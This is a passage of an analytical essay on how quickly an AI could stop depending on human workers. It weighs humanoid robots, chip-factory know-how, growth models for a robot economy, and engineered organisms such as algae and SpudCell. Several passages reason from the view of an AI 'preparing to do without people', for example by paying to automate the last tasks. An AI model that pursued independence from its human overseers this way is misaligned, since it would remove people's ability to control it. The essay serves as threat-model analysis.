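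Redesigning workplaces would also reduce the work that still needs human hands. Binder argues that production requires dexterity because people designed it for their own hands. A robot with a drill mounted on its arm, for example, doesn't need fingers to squeeze the trigger. Lee accepts much of this. He thinks cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people fitted existing machines with bigger knobs.

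Redesign is easiest in a new factory. Most car plants were built for people, and converting one for conventional robots often costs more than the robots, according to Centrum.cz. This is why carmakers are interested in humanoids. Renault uses 11,000 conventional industrial robots but still considers human dexterity irreplaceable. It plans to have ten humanoids at work by the end of 2026 and 350 by the end of 2027.

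Humanoid robots are still far from taking over the work that other machines leave to people. A fixed robotic arm can load a part in as little as 10 seconds, whereas Leju's humanoids take longer than the people they replace. Humanoids have the advantage in smaller factories that often change products, where refitting a fixed arm each time is impractical. City News Service reports that they aren't expected to do more technical car-factory work, such as assembling wiring, for at least eight years.

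Lee regards the number of humanoids as the best early warning of change, because a boom in specialised machines with few humanoids would suggest that people still had an essential role. Cotra would count any automation that removed people from the AI production chain. Lee's argument is convincing about what companies will do while workers are available and affordable, but weaker about what is possible, since a task that nobody has paid to automate isn't necessarily hard to automate. An AI preparing to do without people would have a reason to pay to automate the last 1%, even at a loss.

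### If every chip worker disappeared

Robots would also need the know-how of the workers they replaced. Lee imagines that every employee in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, and asks how long the rest of humanity would take to restart the factories. He thinks it could well take decades. Thousands of workers in Taiwan each have very specific tacit knowledge, such as the settings that one machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

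This thought experiment separates know-how from dexterity, because the people in it have full use of their hands. Lee's estimate of decades is only a guess, and restarting idle factories should be easier than inventing chipmaking was. But a missing detail at any one of hundreds of steps could still ruin every wafer.

Cotra replies that AI companies will have trained their systems on this work before any such disappearance, because automating a chip factory is profitable. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and new factories in the United States struggle to find trained staff. She also replies that AI may become so good at learning that it can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

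The first reply works only if AI is trained while the experts are still there to learn from. It is also more convincing for TSMC than for the small firms that supply it. Clara Collier, the moderator, pointed out that there may be less incentive to train AI on the many components further up the supply chain. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would handle these jobs, so she relies largely on the second reply for obscure suppliers.

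Thinking faster doesn't make an experiment finish sooner, which limits how quickly an AI could learn. If it had to wait six months for finished chips after every change, twenty rounds of correction would take a decade. But engineers can often test a single step in much less time, and an AI could run many tests at once. The longest delays would come from faults that appear only at the end of the process and depend on several earlier steps.

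Current robots also learn physical skills slowly. Leju's robots arrived unable to grip the metal bearing rings steadily and needed about 15,000 practice grasps, according to City News Service. At 40 seconds each, that is nearly 170 hours of practice for a task that a new human worker would probably manage on the first morning.

A chip factory could test both replies. For the first, it could train an AI on everything its experts do, then stop the experts from helping for six months and record every fault that the AI and its robots failed to fix. For the second, it could give the AI the manuals for a machine it had not been trained on, let it run the machine, and count how many attempts it took to match an experienced crew. Good engineers who had never worked in a chip factory should try the same machine for comparison. If the AI passed only the first test, it could keep a familiar factory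 running, but it might not be able to make a missing part itself if a supplier closed. If it passed the second with far fewer attempts than the engineers, Lee's estimate of decades would no longer be a good guide to how long an AI would take.

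## How fast an economy without workers could grow

Once robots can do every job in a chip factory, they can probably do every job in a robot factory too. Robots can then build more robots, so their number can grow exponentially. The growth rate affects how long AI would still need people, because even an AI with the skills to replace millions of workers couldn't do so until there were enough machines to do the work.

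### Why labour limits growth today

A company can build a factory in a year or two, but a new worker takes about two decades to grow up. If output is again proportional to $K^{0.4}L^{0.6}$, doubling the machines and buildings ($K$) while the workforce ($L$) stays the same raises output by only 32%. Doubling them again adds another 32% at twice the cost. Eventually, new investment does little more than replace what wears out. Binder says that today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest on replacing old equipment, because nobody would be available to staff extra factories.

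If factories can build their own workers, labour $L$ can double along with capital $K$, and output doubles too. Growth then depends on how quickly machines can make more machines.

### One machine that makes copies of itself

The simplest case is an economy with only one good, a machine that makes more machines. Suppose the machines are worth $K$ in total and add $V$ of value each year, after paying for materials. A fraction $\delta$ of them wears out each year. If the economy reinvests everything, the stock grows at a rate of

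$$g = \frac{V}{K} - \delta$$

In 2022 American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, a ratio of 48% a year. (Forethought mistakenly gives both figures in billions, but this doesn't change the ratio.) Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value each year and buildings 2–4%, so 8% is a reasonable guess for the two together. Subtracting that leaves a growth rate $g$ of about 40% a year. With continuous compounding, the doubling time is $\ln 2 / g$, or about 1.7 years.

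Forethought's summary table inverts the doubling-time formula by dividing value added by capital. Dividing value added (2.6) by capital (5.4) gives the growth rate before wear. Dividing capital by value added gives 2.1 years, close to the two years in the note's main text. Two years is still slightly too long, because new machines start making more machines before then.

A more serious weakness of the one-good estimate is that the $5.4 trillion leaves out most of the power stations, mines and roads that factories need. A robot economy would have to double that infrastructure as well.

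### Many industries at once

Suppose an economy has a machine industry and a power industry. Making $100 of machines a year uses up $30 of machine parts and $10 of electricity, and requires $100 of machinery already in place. Making the electricity requires another $30 of machinery. The economy therefore uses $130 of machinery to produce $70 of new machines a year, after replacing the parts it uses up. It grows by 54% a year, or 46% if 8% of its machinery wears out each year. A calculation using only the machine industry's $60 of value added and $100 of machinery would give 52% after wear.

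The mix of industries also matters. If this economy started with only $5 of electricity a year, half its machine industry would stand idle until the economy had built more power stations.

With hundreds of industries, economists write the same accounts as

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

Here $x$ lists the output of every industry. The matrix $A$ gives the materials each industry uses up per dollar of output, $D$ gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and $B$ gives the equipment and buildings that must already be in place. All output is reinvested, and none goes to consumers. If every industry depends on the others, at least indirectly, only one value of $g$ allows all the outputs to be positive. That value is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which such an economy can grow. John von Neumann showed how to calculate it.

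### Binder's estimate

Binder calculated this rate from the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He used the 398 of the 402 industries whose main product is also listed as a separate commodity. He took each industry's stock of equipment, and how fast it wears out, from other official statistics.

He then replaced every worker with a machine and left production methods as they were in 2017. A robot body costs $30,000 and runs almost around the clock, so it replaces about four full-time people. An AI server with eight GPUs costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 people. That last figure depends on an estimate of how much computing power matches a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of ten thousand.

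His central result is a growth rate of 0.788 a year, which doubles the economy in under 11 months. This assumes "emergency utilisation", which means running factories as hard as possible in a national emergency. At today's working hours, the rate is 0.56 and doubling takes about 15 months.

Making robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the economy's doubling time from 15 months to just over two years. Binder says in his article that such an increase wouldn't significantly affect growth. That understates the change, but an economy that doubled every two years would still grow more than ten times as fast as the American economy does now. The effect is limited because most of what the economy has to copy is buildings, metalworking machines and power equipment, whose cost doesn't depend on the price of robots.

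Construction takes time, and this matters more the faster an economy grows. If machines would grow at a rate $a$ when ready at once, but each one starts work $\tau$ years after the economy pays for it, the actual rate satisfies

$$g = a\,e^{-g\tau}$$

When $a$ is 0.8, a six-month delay cuts growth to 0.59 a year and a two-year delay cuts it to 0.38. The doubling time rises from 10 months to 14 with the shorter delay and 22 with the longer one. Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, which is fast. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years and advanced chip factories take two to four. However, the average delay is only about half the construction time, because builders buy materials as they go.

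Growth would also use up the best ores and oilfields. Copper is the most worrying metal. The average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, and below roughly 0.1% the copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, where extracting them could take hundreds of times as much energy. An economy ten times today's size would be close to that limit. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, with cables that are thicker but weigh half as much. Mining is only about 1% of output, so Binder finds that realistic increases in the cost of metals reduce growth by only about 0.02 a year.

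Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times the size would use up most of the remaining reserves. Binder thinks that, at today's costs, an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double.

The table combines these effects, with mining's equipment needs doubled to allow for worse ores and a partial move away from fossil fuels. The last row accounts for people consuming part of the output, using a standard economic model of saving.

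| | Emergency utilisation | Every plant running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| With construction delays and costlier mining | 0.59 a year (1.2 years to double) | 0.95 a year (9 months) |
| With consumption as well | 0.32 a year (2.2 years) | 0.57 a year (1.2 years) |

Binder regards his estimate as conservative because it keeps methods that suit human workers. Unstaffed factories wouldn't need offices or payroll departments. They could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. Some old methods might also suit an economy in which labour is nearly free. A steel mill of 1947, for example, employed far more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per ton of steel. With such changes, he puts the doubling time at four to eight months, though he is much less sure of the size of each gain.

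However, an input-output table can't show whether an industry would be hard to expand, for example because its suppliers rely on tacit knowledge that others can't easily copy. The equation assumes that doubling the inputs always doubles the output. It also ignores trade, so it treats the EUV machines that American chip factories buy from the Netherlands as if American industry could make them with its usual methods.

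### The first few years

A robot economy couldn't grow at its maximum rate from the start, because today's economy produces plenty of restaurant meals and medical care but too few machine tools. Binder's 71-sector model of the transition assumes that robots can already do all the work and that people's consumption never falls below today's level.

In his model, the machinery and metal industries double within months. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the essential industries because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. If people save half of what the economy produces and new plants take six months to come into use, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. These figures describe the fastest path a single planner could choose. Real investors would hesitate and sometimes build the wrong things, so the figures are closer to a best case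 than a forecast.

Starting small delays the build-out surprisingly little. Binder estimates that if investors put 13% of national output into an automated industry that reinvests everything, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it takes about twelve. The second investment is 130 times smaller, but an industry that doubles roughly every year makes up the difference in about seven years.

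AI might stop needing people well before output has doubled many times. In Binder's model, there are more than 20 million robots around the fourth year. If each does the work of four people, they could do the work of 80 million, more than the tens of millions of people who Cotra guesses sustain AI today. Many of those robots would be busy building new factories, and some would be in the wrong places. Still, once robots can do all the jobs, a few years of building looks like enough, though that is longer than the couple of years Cotra allows for adoption.

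A lack of demand seems unlikely to stop the early growth. One reader of Binder's calculation asked who would buy the output, since nobody wants a new car every other day. But according to Binder's article, giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or more than three doublings. After that, much would depend on what the owners wanted, and another reader pointed out that rival states could spend any amount on an arms race.

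### Forethought's estimates

Forethought also estimates a doubling time of about one year, using two simpler methods. One compares manufacturing output with capital. This gives about two years, which Forethought shortens by assuming that AI could make factories two to four times as productive. Binder was one of two people who suggested this method, so its agreement with his result is not independent evidence.

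The other method asks how long a robot would take to earn the cost of building another. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and matches the best workers, who are twice as productive as the average, would earn $240,000. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. (The ratio for this method is upside down in the table too.)

But the number of robots would take longer to double than the five months a robot takes to earn back its price. That price covers the use of an existing factory, whose cost the maker normally spreads over perhaps ten years of production. Doubling the number of robots in one year means doubling the factories too, so each robot carries ten times as much of their cost. Building quickly is also expensive. These corrections raise Forethought's estimate of the doubling time to one or two years, and cheap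 AI engineering brings it back to about one. This is also why Binder's $30,000 robot could earn back its price in six weeks while his whole economy takes about a year to double.

Forethought's two estimates put the first doubling time at about one year, but it concludes that the first doublings will probably take "a few years". The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two. Forethought also expects growth to speed up, because in many industries costs halve after production has doubled between one and five times, and robots that cost half as much to make can multiply twice as fast. It uses the doubling times of small animals, which are days or weeks, as a guide to the eventual limit.

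### When one task in twenty still needs people

All these estimates assume that machines can do every task. A bottleneck task is one that nobody can yet automate and that limits total output because doing more of the other tasks can't make up for it.

Binder argues that the economy could grow a lot even if a few bottleneck tasks still needed people. If 100 million people are spread evenly over 20 equally large tasks, five million work on each. Once machines take over 19 of the tasks, all 100 million people can do the last one, so output can grow twentyfold before the economy runs short of workers. At one doubling a year, that takes a little over four years. Binder expects somebody to have automated the last task by then.

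The arithmetic is right if people can change jobs. Many former office workers could learn to fit cables, but few could quickly learn to find faults in an EUV machine. If the last task needs ten years of experience, the limit is the number of people who already have it. The one in 20 also has to be a share of working hours, because counting tasks can give rare ones the same weight as common ones.

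### Weak links

The strongest case for slow growth comes from two economists at Stanford. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe production as a chain of tasks that is only about as strong as its weakest link. They write total output as

$$Y = \left(\int_0^1 \alpha_i\,Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $Y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that the economy gets done and $\alpha_i$ is that task's importance. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When $\sigma$ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of the others gives a finite output. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3.

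Suppose that some tasks account for a share $s$ of all spending and that machines suddenly do them without limit. If nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Cognitive work accounts for about a third, and making all of it unlimited would raise output by just under a fifth.

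These results depend heavily on $\sigma$. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), other models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67. At the paper's central value of 0.61, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by nearly 90%.

The weak-link model can match Binder's twentyfold growth when workers can change jobs. If people must always do 5% of tasks and everyone stays in their old job, the formula gives a gain of only 3.6 times. In an appendix, Jones and Tonetti work through a simpler case in which people are equally good at every task and those who lose their work to machines move to the remaining tasks. Moving them multiplies output by another 20, for a total gain of 72 times over an economy where people do everything. If $\sigma$ falls to zero, so that no task can make up for any other, the total gain is exactly 20, the same as Binder's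 figure.

The main disagreement is about when machines will take over the remaining tasks. Binder assumes machines can do every task from the start, while Jones and Tonetti project the pace of automation from historical data. They estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They also assume people get better at the remaining tasks by only 0.5% a year, so those tasks hold back the rest of the economy until machines can do them.

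If automation continues at the pace of private business as a whole, Jones and Tonetti find that growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been if growth had stayed at 2%. They also try a case in which machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as computers have. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and nearly reaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (Infinite income means that the model has stopped being realistic, but it shows that nothing in it slows the growth any more.)

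These figures may change, since the March 2026 draft is marked "preliminary". In the January version, Jones and Tonetti had put the income gain by 2060 at 19%, and they described their use of ChatGPT to measure past automation as the weak link in their results. They had asked it to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each was automated in different years. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. According to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a later version lowers the elasticity to 0.2 but has growth reaching 13% by 2040 in the fastest case.

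Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, lists the assumptions that make growth slow in Jones and Tonetti's model. The model assumes that new ideas improve machines at all tasks together, whereas real companies would put their best researchers on whatever was holding up production. It has no digital workers that a company can copy, and it takes its settings from decades of data that include very little of the recent progress in AI. Coey admits that suggesting changes is much easier than building a better model, but *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

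Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour. This is mostly right. A shortage of electricity would still hold back a robot economy, but unlike a shortage of experienced technicians, it is one that robots can fix by building power stations. When machines can do every task, output in Jones and Tonetti's equation becomes proportional to the stock of machines, as in the one-good economy. The blogger expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

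That forecast requires much better robots than the ones factories were testing in late 2026. The historical trend is a poor guide here, though, because a general-purpose robot would take over thousands of small tasks at once, while most past machines took over one or two. Jones (2026) says in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of the weak links. If he is right, growth would stay low until most of the work was already automated, so it would give little warning that AI was about to stop needing people.

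### Would chips hold everything up?

Chipmaking is the industry most likely to break the assumption that any industry can simply copy itself. An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip factory in the United States has estimated how much AI could speed up chipmaking's growth. He imagined an AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed, then added capable humanoid robots. The world's chipmaking capacity would still grow by only 8.4–9.1% a year over the next two or three years, compared with 7% without the AI. Capacity for the most advanced chips would grow by 16.8–18.2% instead of 14%.

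His reasons are mostly about time. ASML makes roughly 65 EUV machines a year, and each takes seven to nine months to assemble and set up in a chip factory. Engineers can't reliably predict how a change at one step will affect a later one, so they have to process real wafers, look for defects and try again, and each attempt can take months. Concrete can take about a month to reach full strength. He thinks robots wouldn't help much, because machines already do nearly everything except repairs, and new technicians can learn the basics in a few months. That last point is hard to reconcile with Lee's view that much of the know-how takes years to acquire, but it deserves some weight because it comes from someone who works in a chip factory.

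The figures are less precise than they look. The engineer thinks AI would raise the growth rate by 20–30%, and multiplying 7% by 1.2 and 1.3 gives 8.4% and 9.1%. He calls this a guess based on his experience. His estimate also covers only two or three years, when most new capacity would come from factories and machines that companies had already ordered. Even in Binder's model, energy output takes longer than that to double.

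The same question came up in the comments under Binder's calculation, where one reader had thought that the main obstacle to rapid growth might be doubling the production of advanced chips every year. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment a robot economy needs, and that it could make up for long construction times by starting more factories at once. The reader replied that this only works if huge spending can quickly expand a very complex industry, and that chips might become the limit after the fourth doubling even if they weren't at the first. Binder conceded that he hadn't studied chipmaking in detail and that one of his broad industry categories could contain a problem he had missed.

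He later gave each industry its own construction delay and added time for chip factories to get their processes working. The economy still doubled in about a year. But he had removed all regulatory delays and assumed every project would match the fastest on record, so the result doesn't resolve the reader's doubt about whether ASML and its suppliers could expand that quickly.

How much chip supply would limit growth depends on how many chips each AI worker needs. At Binder's 130 workers per server, doing the work of 100 million people takes about 770,000 servers, or roughly six million GPUs. If each worker needed a hundred times as much computing, which is about the top of the plausible range, it would take roughly 600 million GPUs, and chips could well be the tightest limit. Binder accepts that far higher computing costs could slow growth considerably, but expects AI to become more efficient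 soon.

More efficient software could add more AI labour than new chip factories. Forethought estimates that software improvements double the amount of AI work each chip can do at least once a year. If that continued and the stock of advanced chips grew by 18% a year, the amount of AI labour would more than double each year. Another reader noted that older kinds of chip, which don't need EUV machines, would be much easier to make in large numbers and might be good enough for many of the controllers inside robots and factory equipment. Slow chip production would therefore limit growth most if software progress had stalled and every robot needed the latest chips.

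The Samsung engineer said he would change his mind if ASML, with AI's help, increased its output from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. A much smaller increase, despite heavy spending and capable AI engineers, would suggest that Binder's one-year doubling time is too short for any economy that relies on the most advanced chips.

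## Engineered biology in place of human-supplied services

Algae make more algae out of sunlight, air, water and a few dissolved minerals, without mines, power stations or repair crews. A very capable AI might be able to use this ability for its own purposes through synthetic biology, the design and building of organisms or cell parts to do chosen work. An AI that could grow what it needed wouldn't have to replicate ASML's suppliers or wait for robots to build enough factories. It might then stop needing people years earlier than estimates for a robot economy suggest.

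### From algae to industry

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this route in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on their website. They start with algae, which they describe as solar-powered factories that copy themselves. A single alga can be about a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) wide, and a population can double in less than a day. Algae already exist, so such factories are possible.

Ribosomes build the proteins in every living cell. The cell copies a gene from its DNA into a strand of messenger RNA, and a ribosome reads the strand three letters at a time. Each three-letter group, or codon, either specifies one of 20 amino acids or marks the end of the protein. The ribosome links the amino acids into a chain, at up to about 20 a second in bacteria, and the chain folds into a shape that depends on their order. People can therefore change the protein a cell makes by changing its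 DNA.

Proteins can make materials that aren't protein. In bone, cells lay down a scaffold of collagen, and other proteins help calcium and phosphate crystallise in it. In plants, enzymes (proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions) make the components of lignin, which stiffens wood. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a designer who understood proteins well enough could use ribosomes to make small tools, use those to make better tools from stronger materials, and eventually produce almost anything without human industry.

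They also argue that a designer could do better than evolution, which mostly keeps changes that help straight away and can't redesign an organ from scratch. The nerve from a giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the whole neck, around the main artery from the heart and back up again, because that route was short in fish. Evolution is also slow. A mutation that gives a 3% advantage takes 768 generations on average to spread through a population of 100,000. (The website's figure for a population of a million, 2,763 generations, is three times too high. The formula behind the first figure, $2\ln N/s$, gives 921 for the same advantage.)

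The claims about algae, ribosomes, bone and wood are textbook biology. It is less certain that engineered organisms could make nearly everything industry makes, rather than just the materials organisms already make. The giraffe's badly routed nerve shows that better giraffes are possible, but it also shows why they would be hard to design, since engineers would have to start from cells whose parts interact in thousands of unplanned ways.

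### What cells could take over

People supply AI with energy, materials, assembly, repair and computing hardware. Living things provide some form of all five, though some forms are much less useful to an AI than others.

Algae collect enough energy to feed themselves, but they would be a poor source of electricity. Averaged over day and night, a sunny place gets about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre. Algae in a good pond store about 2% of that, or 4 watts, and a power plant that burned them would lose more than half of it. A solar panel turns about 20% of the sunlight into electricity, or 40 watts. A data centre using 100 megawatts would need 2.5 square kilometres of panels or about 60 square kilometres of pond. Algae do have the advantage that nobody has to manufacture them.

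Cells are very good at making carbon-based materials such as wood, silk and rubber, and some build hard parts from minerals, such as the calcium carbonate in mollusc shells. They don't make steel or copper wire, because life works in water and at temperatures no higher than a little over 100°C, where iron rusts and no useful metal melts. Diatoms, a kind of alga, build glassy shells out of silica, which is chemically the same as quartz, but turning silica into the silicon in a computer chip takes a furnace and a purification plant, and no known organism can do either step.

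Organisms are extremely good at assembling things, but only within a narrow range. A seed contains everything needed to organise the growth of a tree weighing several tonnes. But biologists can't write DNA that grows a pump of a given size, because the shape of a leaf or a limb comes from many genes acting together as the organism grows. They can order a new protein, but they still have to get proteins to form the larger structure.

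Cells can heal a broken bone without a technician, but they repair only living tissue, so they could not fix a failed electrical transformer. Populations of engineered cells also drift away from their design. Making a product for an AI uses energy, so a mutant cell that stops making it can grow faster. Suppose one cell in a million is a mutant that doubles 10% more often than the working cells. After the working cells have doubled about 200 times, half the population will be mutants. That takes a little over six months for algae that double daily and about four days for bacteria that double every half-hour. Manufacturers handle this by restarting from frozen stock, and a designer could also try to make the cell's survival depend on making the product.

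Computing is the service that engineered biology is least suited to supply to today's AI. Human brains show that living tissue can support intelligence on about 20 watts, but current AI is software for chips, and nobody knows how to move it onto nerve cells. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than the fastest neurons, and they expect a superintelligence on existing hardware to think at least 10,000 times faster than people. An AI that moved into grown brains would probably lose that speed. Logic circuits inside a single cell are slower still, because the cell usually has to build up a protein before a gene switches on, which takes minutes.

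### How fast organisms multiply

Forethought estimates that an industry of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, and it bases this largely on how fast animal populations double. Small things are generally quicker to build than large ones, partly because they have more surface for their weight and so can take in material faster. Some bacteria double in hours, but Forethought excludes them because they are probably too simple to build complex machines. It uses animals with brains, which can respond to their surroundings in sophisticated ways. Fruit fly populations can double in days in ideal conditions. Flies may be too weak and limited to rebuild an economy, so Forethought adds a more cautious example, rats, whose populations take about six weeks to double.

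A second calculation supports the first. Forethought assumes that humanlike robots would use 100 watts each and could run on 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which allows for 100 trillion robots. That is a billion times as many as had been built when the note came out. If doubling gets faster as production grows, at the rates seen in other industries, a one-year doubling time would shrink to between a few days and a few hours by the time robots reached that limit. At the most optimistic rate, it would shrink to less than a second. No factory can build a robot that fast, so the trend must break at some point, but we can't work out from this calculation when that would happen.

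Readers criticized the comparison with animals from both sides. One asked why evolution should set an upper limit, since a cheetah's speed doesn't limit how fast a vehicle can go. Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term. He thought the true limit could be faster, because engineers might outdo evolution, or slower, because a fruit fly can't do what an economy needs.

Another reader objected that animals grow quickly because they eat. A fruit fly gets its sugars and amino acids ready-made from fruit that a tree took months to grow, whereas industry starts with rock. The time a system needs to produce its own weight is roughly

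$$T = \frac{e}{p}$$

where $e$ is the energy it takes to make a kilogram of the system and $p$ is the power that each kilogram can put into the work. The reader estimated $e$ at about 100 megajoules for industrial equipment and $p$ at 1 to 10 watts, which gives a time of four months to three years. For an animal surrounded by food, he put $e$ at about 1 megajoule. With the same power, the time falls to between one and twelve days.

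This explains much of the gap between flies and factories, but some plants also double in days, without eating anything alive. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, builds itself from carbon dioxide, water and dissolved minerals, and its published doubling times run from 1.3 to 4.5 days. However, duckweed doesn't have to crush and melt ore. The comparison with organisms therefore works best for a technology made mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and is of little use for one that needs copper and steel.

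### Where the sunlight runs out

A doubling time also doesn't show when the doubling will stop. Suppose an AI starts with one gram of algae, by dry weight, that doubles every day. After 40 days there are $2^{40}$ grams, or about 1.1 million tonnes. To double again the next day, the algae need enough light to grow by another 1.1 million tonnes.

The energy figures for the pond give the area. At 200 watts per square metre, a day's sunlight comes to about 17 megajoules. Algae that store 2% of it keep 350 kilojoules, and dry algae contain roughly 20 kilojoules per gram, so each square metre can grow about 17 grams a day. If $M$ is the weight of algae and $p$ is now this daily growth per square metre, the area needed for the next doubling is

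$$A = \frac{M}{p} = \frac{1.1\times10^{12}\ \text{g}}{17\ \text{g/m}^2} \approx 65{,}000\ \text{km}^2$$

That is about the size of Lithuania. Thirteen days later, the algae would need more than the entire surface of the Earth. If they stored 5% of the light instead of 2%, the initial area would fall to about 26,000 square kilometres, but their growth would cancel that saving in less than two days.

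In a smaller pond of one square kilometre, daily doubling stops sooner, around day 24, at 17 tonnes. After that the pond can add only 17 tonnes a day, so producing a million tonnes would take about 160 years. Nutrient shortages could end the fast growth even earlier. Iron often limits how much algae can grow, and the crop also needs nitrogen and phosphorus.

Fast doubling is therefore mainly useful for starting up. It could take an AI from a test tube to a full pond in weeks, but after that, output depends on land and water, and people or machines have to dig the pond. A pond the size of Lithuania could grow 400 million tonnes of algae a year, about a fifth of the weight of the world's steel production, but somebody would still have to find a way to get more useful products from the cells.

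The same limit applies to a more ambitious idea that a reader proposed in the comments on Forethought's note. It starts with 1,000 engineered creatures the size of fruit flies, each weighing a milligram and doubling in number every two days. After 100 days they would weigh a billion tonnes in total. They would then merge, through something like a caterpillar's metamorphosis, into ten billion living robots of 100 kilograms each, which could build mines and factories.

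The arithmetic of the doubling is right, but the flies would need a lot of food. If they are 70% water and turn a tenth of their dry food into new flies, they would need about 3 billion tonnes, roughly the world's annual cereal harvest, and half of that in the last two days. Davidson also doubted that the flies could merge. Metamorphosis rebuilds one animal, and he knew of no case in which millions of animals combine into a larger one. A reader of *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, a forum post about whether AI could replace industry without nanotechnology, adds that the merging flies might produce too much waste heat. If the flies stayed separate, they would need far more sophisticated behaviour than any real fly has. Another suggestion was to give them antennae so that a central AI could steer them, but their legs would still be weak.

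### What biologists had built by late 2026

Biologists can rewrite the whole genome of a bacterium. The 64 possible codons encode only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many codons are synonyms. They can replace every instance of one codon with a synonym, and the cell will still make the same proteins. They can then give the unused codon a new meaning.

*Trimming the genomic fat*, a review of such work, describes how researchers made Syn61, a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that uses 61 codons. They joined synthetic pieces of 10,000 DNA letters into 37 fragments of about 100,000 letters each. They swapped these into living bacteria a few at a time, producing seven strains with partly synthetic genomes, and then combined the synthetic sections into one cell.

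A later design goes further and removes seven codons. *Synthetic genomes unveil the effects of synonymous recoding* describes how software first separated overlapping genes, then replaced the unwanted codons, and finally deleted repeats and other sequences that are hard to manufacture. The designers divided the result into 86 segments of about 50,000 letters each and had the whole genome synthesised.

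Freed codons let a ribosome use amino acids that normal cells don't, which widens the range of things it can make. In one recoded strain, a codon that used to mean "stop" now adds an artificial amino acid to the protein. According to *Advances in large DNA fragment assembly for microbial cell factory engineering*, this could lead to new drugs, industrial enzymes and biological polymers, and one change to the strain raised its output of the target protein 2.5-fold. The four million rewritten letters are weaker evidence that people can design organisms than their number might suggest, because the aim was to respell an existing bacterium without changing how it works.

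Other researchers delete genes to find the smallest set a cell can live on. The Greek news site LiFO reports that even in these stripped-down bacteria, the purpose of dozens of essential genes is still largely unknown. Deans writes in *Meet SpudCell* that minimal cells usually lack the independence, resilience and metabolism of natural ones. A manufacturer might accept these weaknesses inside a clean tank, but an AI with no staff would want a cell that could survive in uncontrolled conditions, such as a pond.

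In July 2026, a team led by Kate Adamala at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, a cell built from non-living ingredients. It has a fatty membrane around seven small loops of designed DNA and the molecules needed to read them. One of its proteins helps the membrane gather material from the surroundings until it bends and splits in two. *Scientists say they have built a cell from scratch* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the cell has reproduced for about five generations, taking around 12 hours for each, whereas *E. coli* divides every 30 minutes. Five generations turn one cell into 32 at most. Hunt gives the cell's contents as 150 to 200 molecules, which presumably means kinds of molecule. The research had not been peer reviewed when the team announced it.

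Scientists and journalists disagree about whether SpudCell is alive. According to the University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle*, it can perform the fundamental functions of life. Saey (2026), in *No, the 'first synthetic life' isn't alive*, rejects the label. An AI that wants to do without people would care more about how much the cell can make for itself, which is very little. Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026) reports that the cell dies without constant deliveries of food and ribosomes. SpudCell is therefore still far from closure, since ribosomes are the machines on which Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends.

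SpudCell is feeble, but Adamala knows every ingredient in it and the concentration of each, which nobody can claim for a natural cell. That makes SpudCell a better starting point for engineering than it seems. It can also evolve a little, since cells whose DNA helps them absorb food take over after a few generations.

AI has made it much easier to design single proteins. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape into which a chain of amino acids will fold, a problem biologists had worked on for decades. Models such as RFdiffusion propose new proteins with a desired shape. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, was trained on trillions of letters of DNA and can generate long stretches of genome. Laboratories then have to test which of the proposals work. None of these models can turn a description of a machine into the genome of an organism that would grow it.

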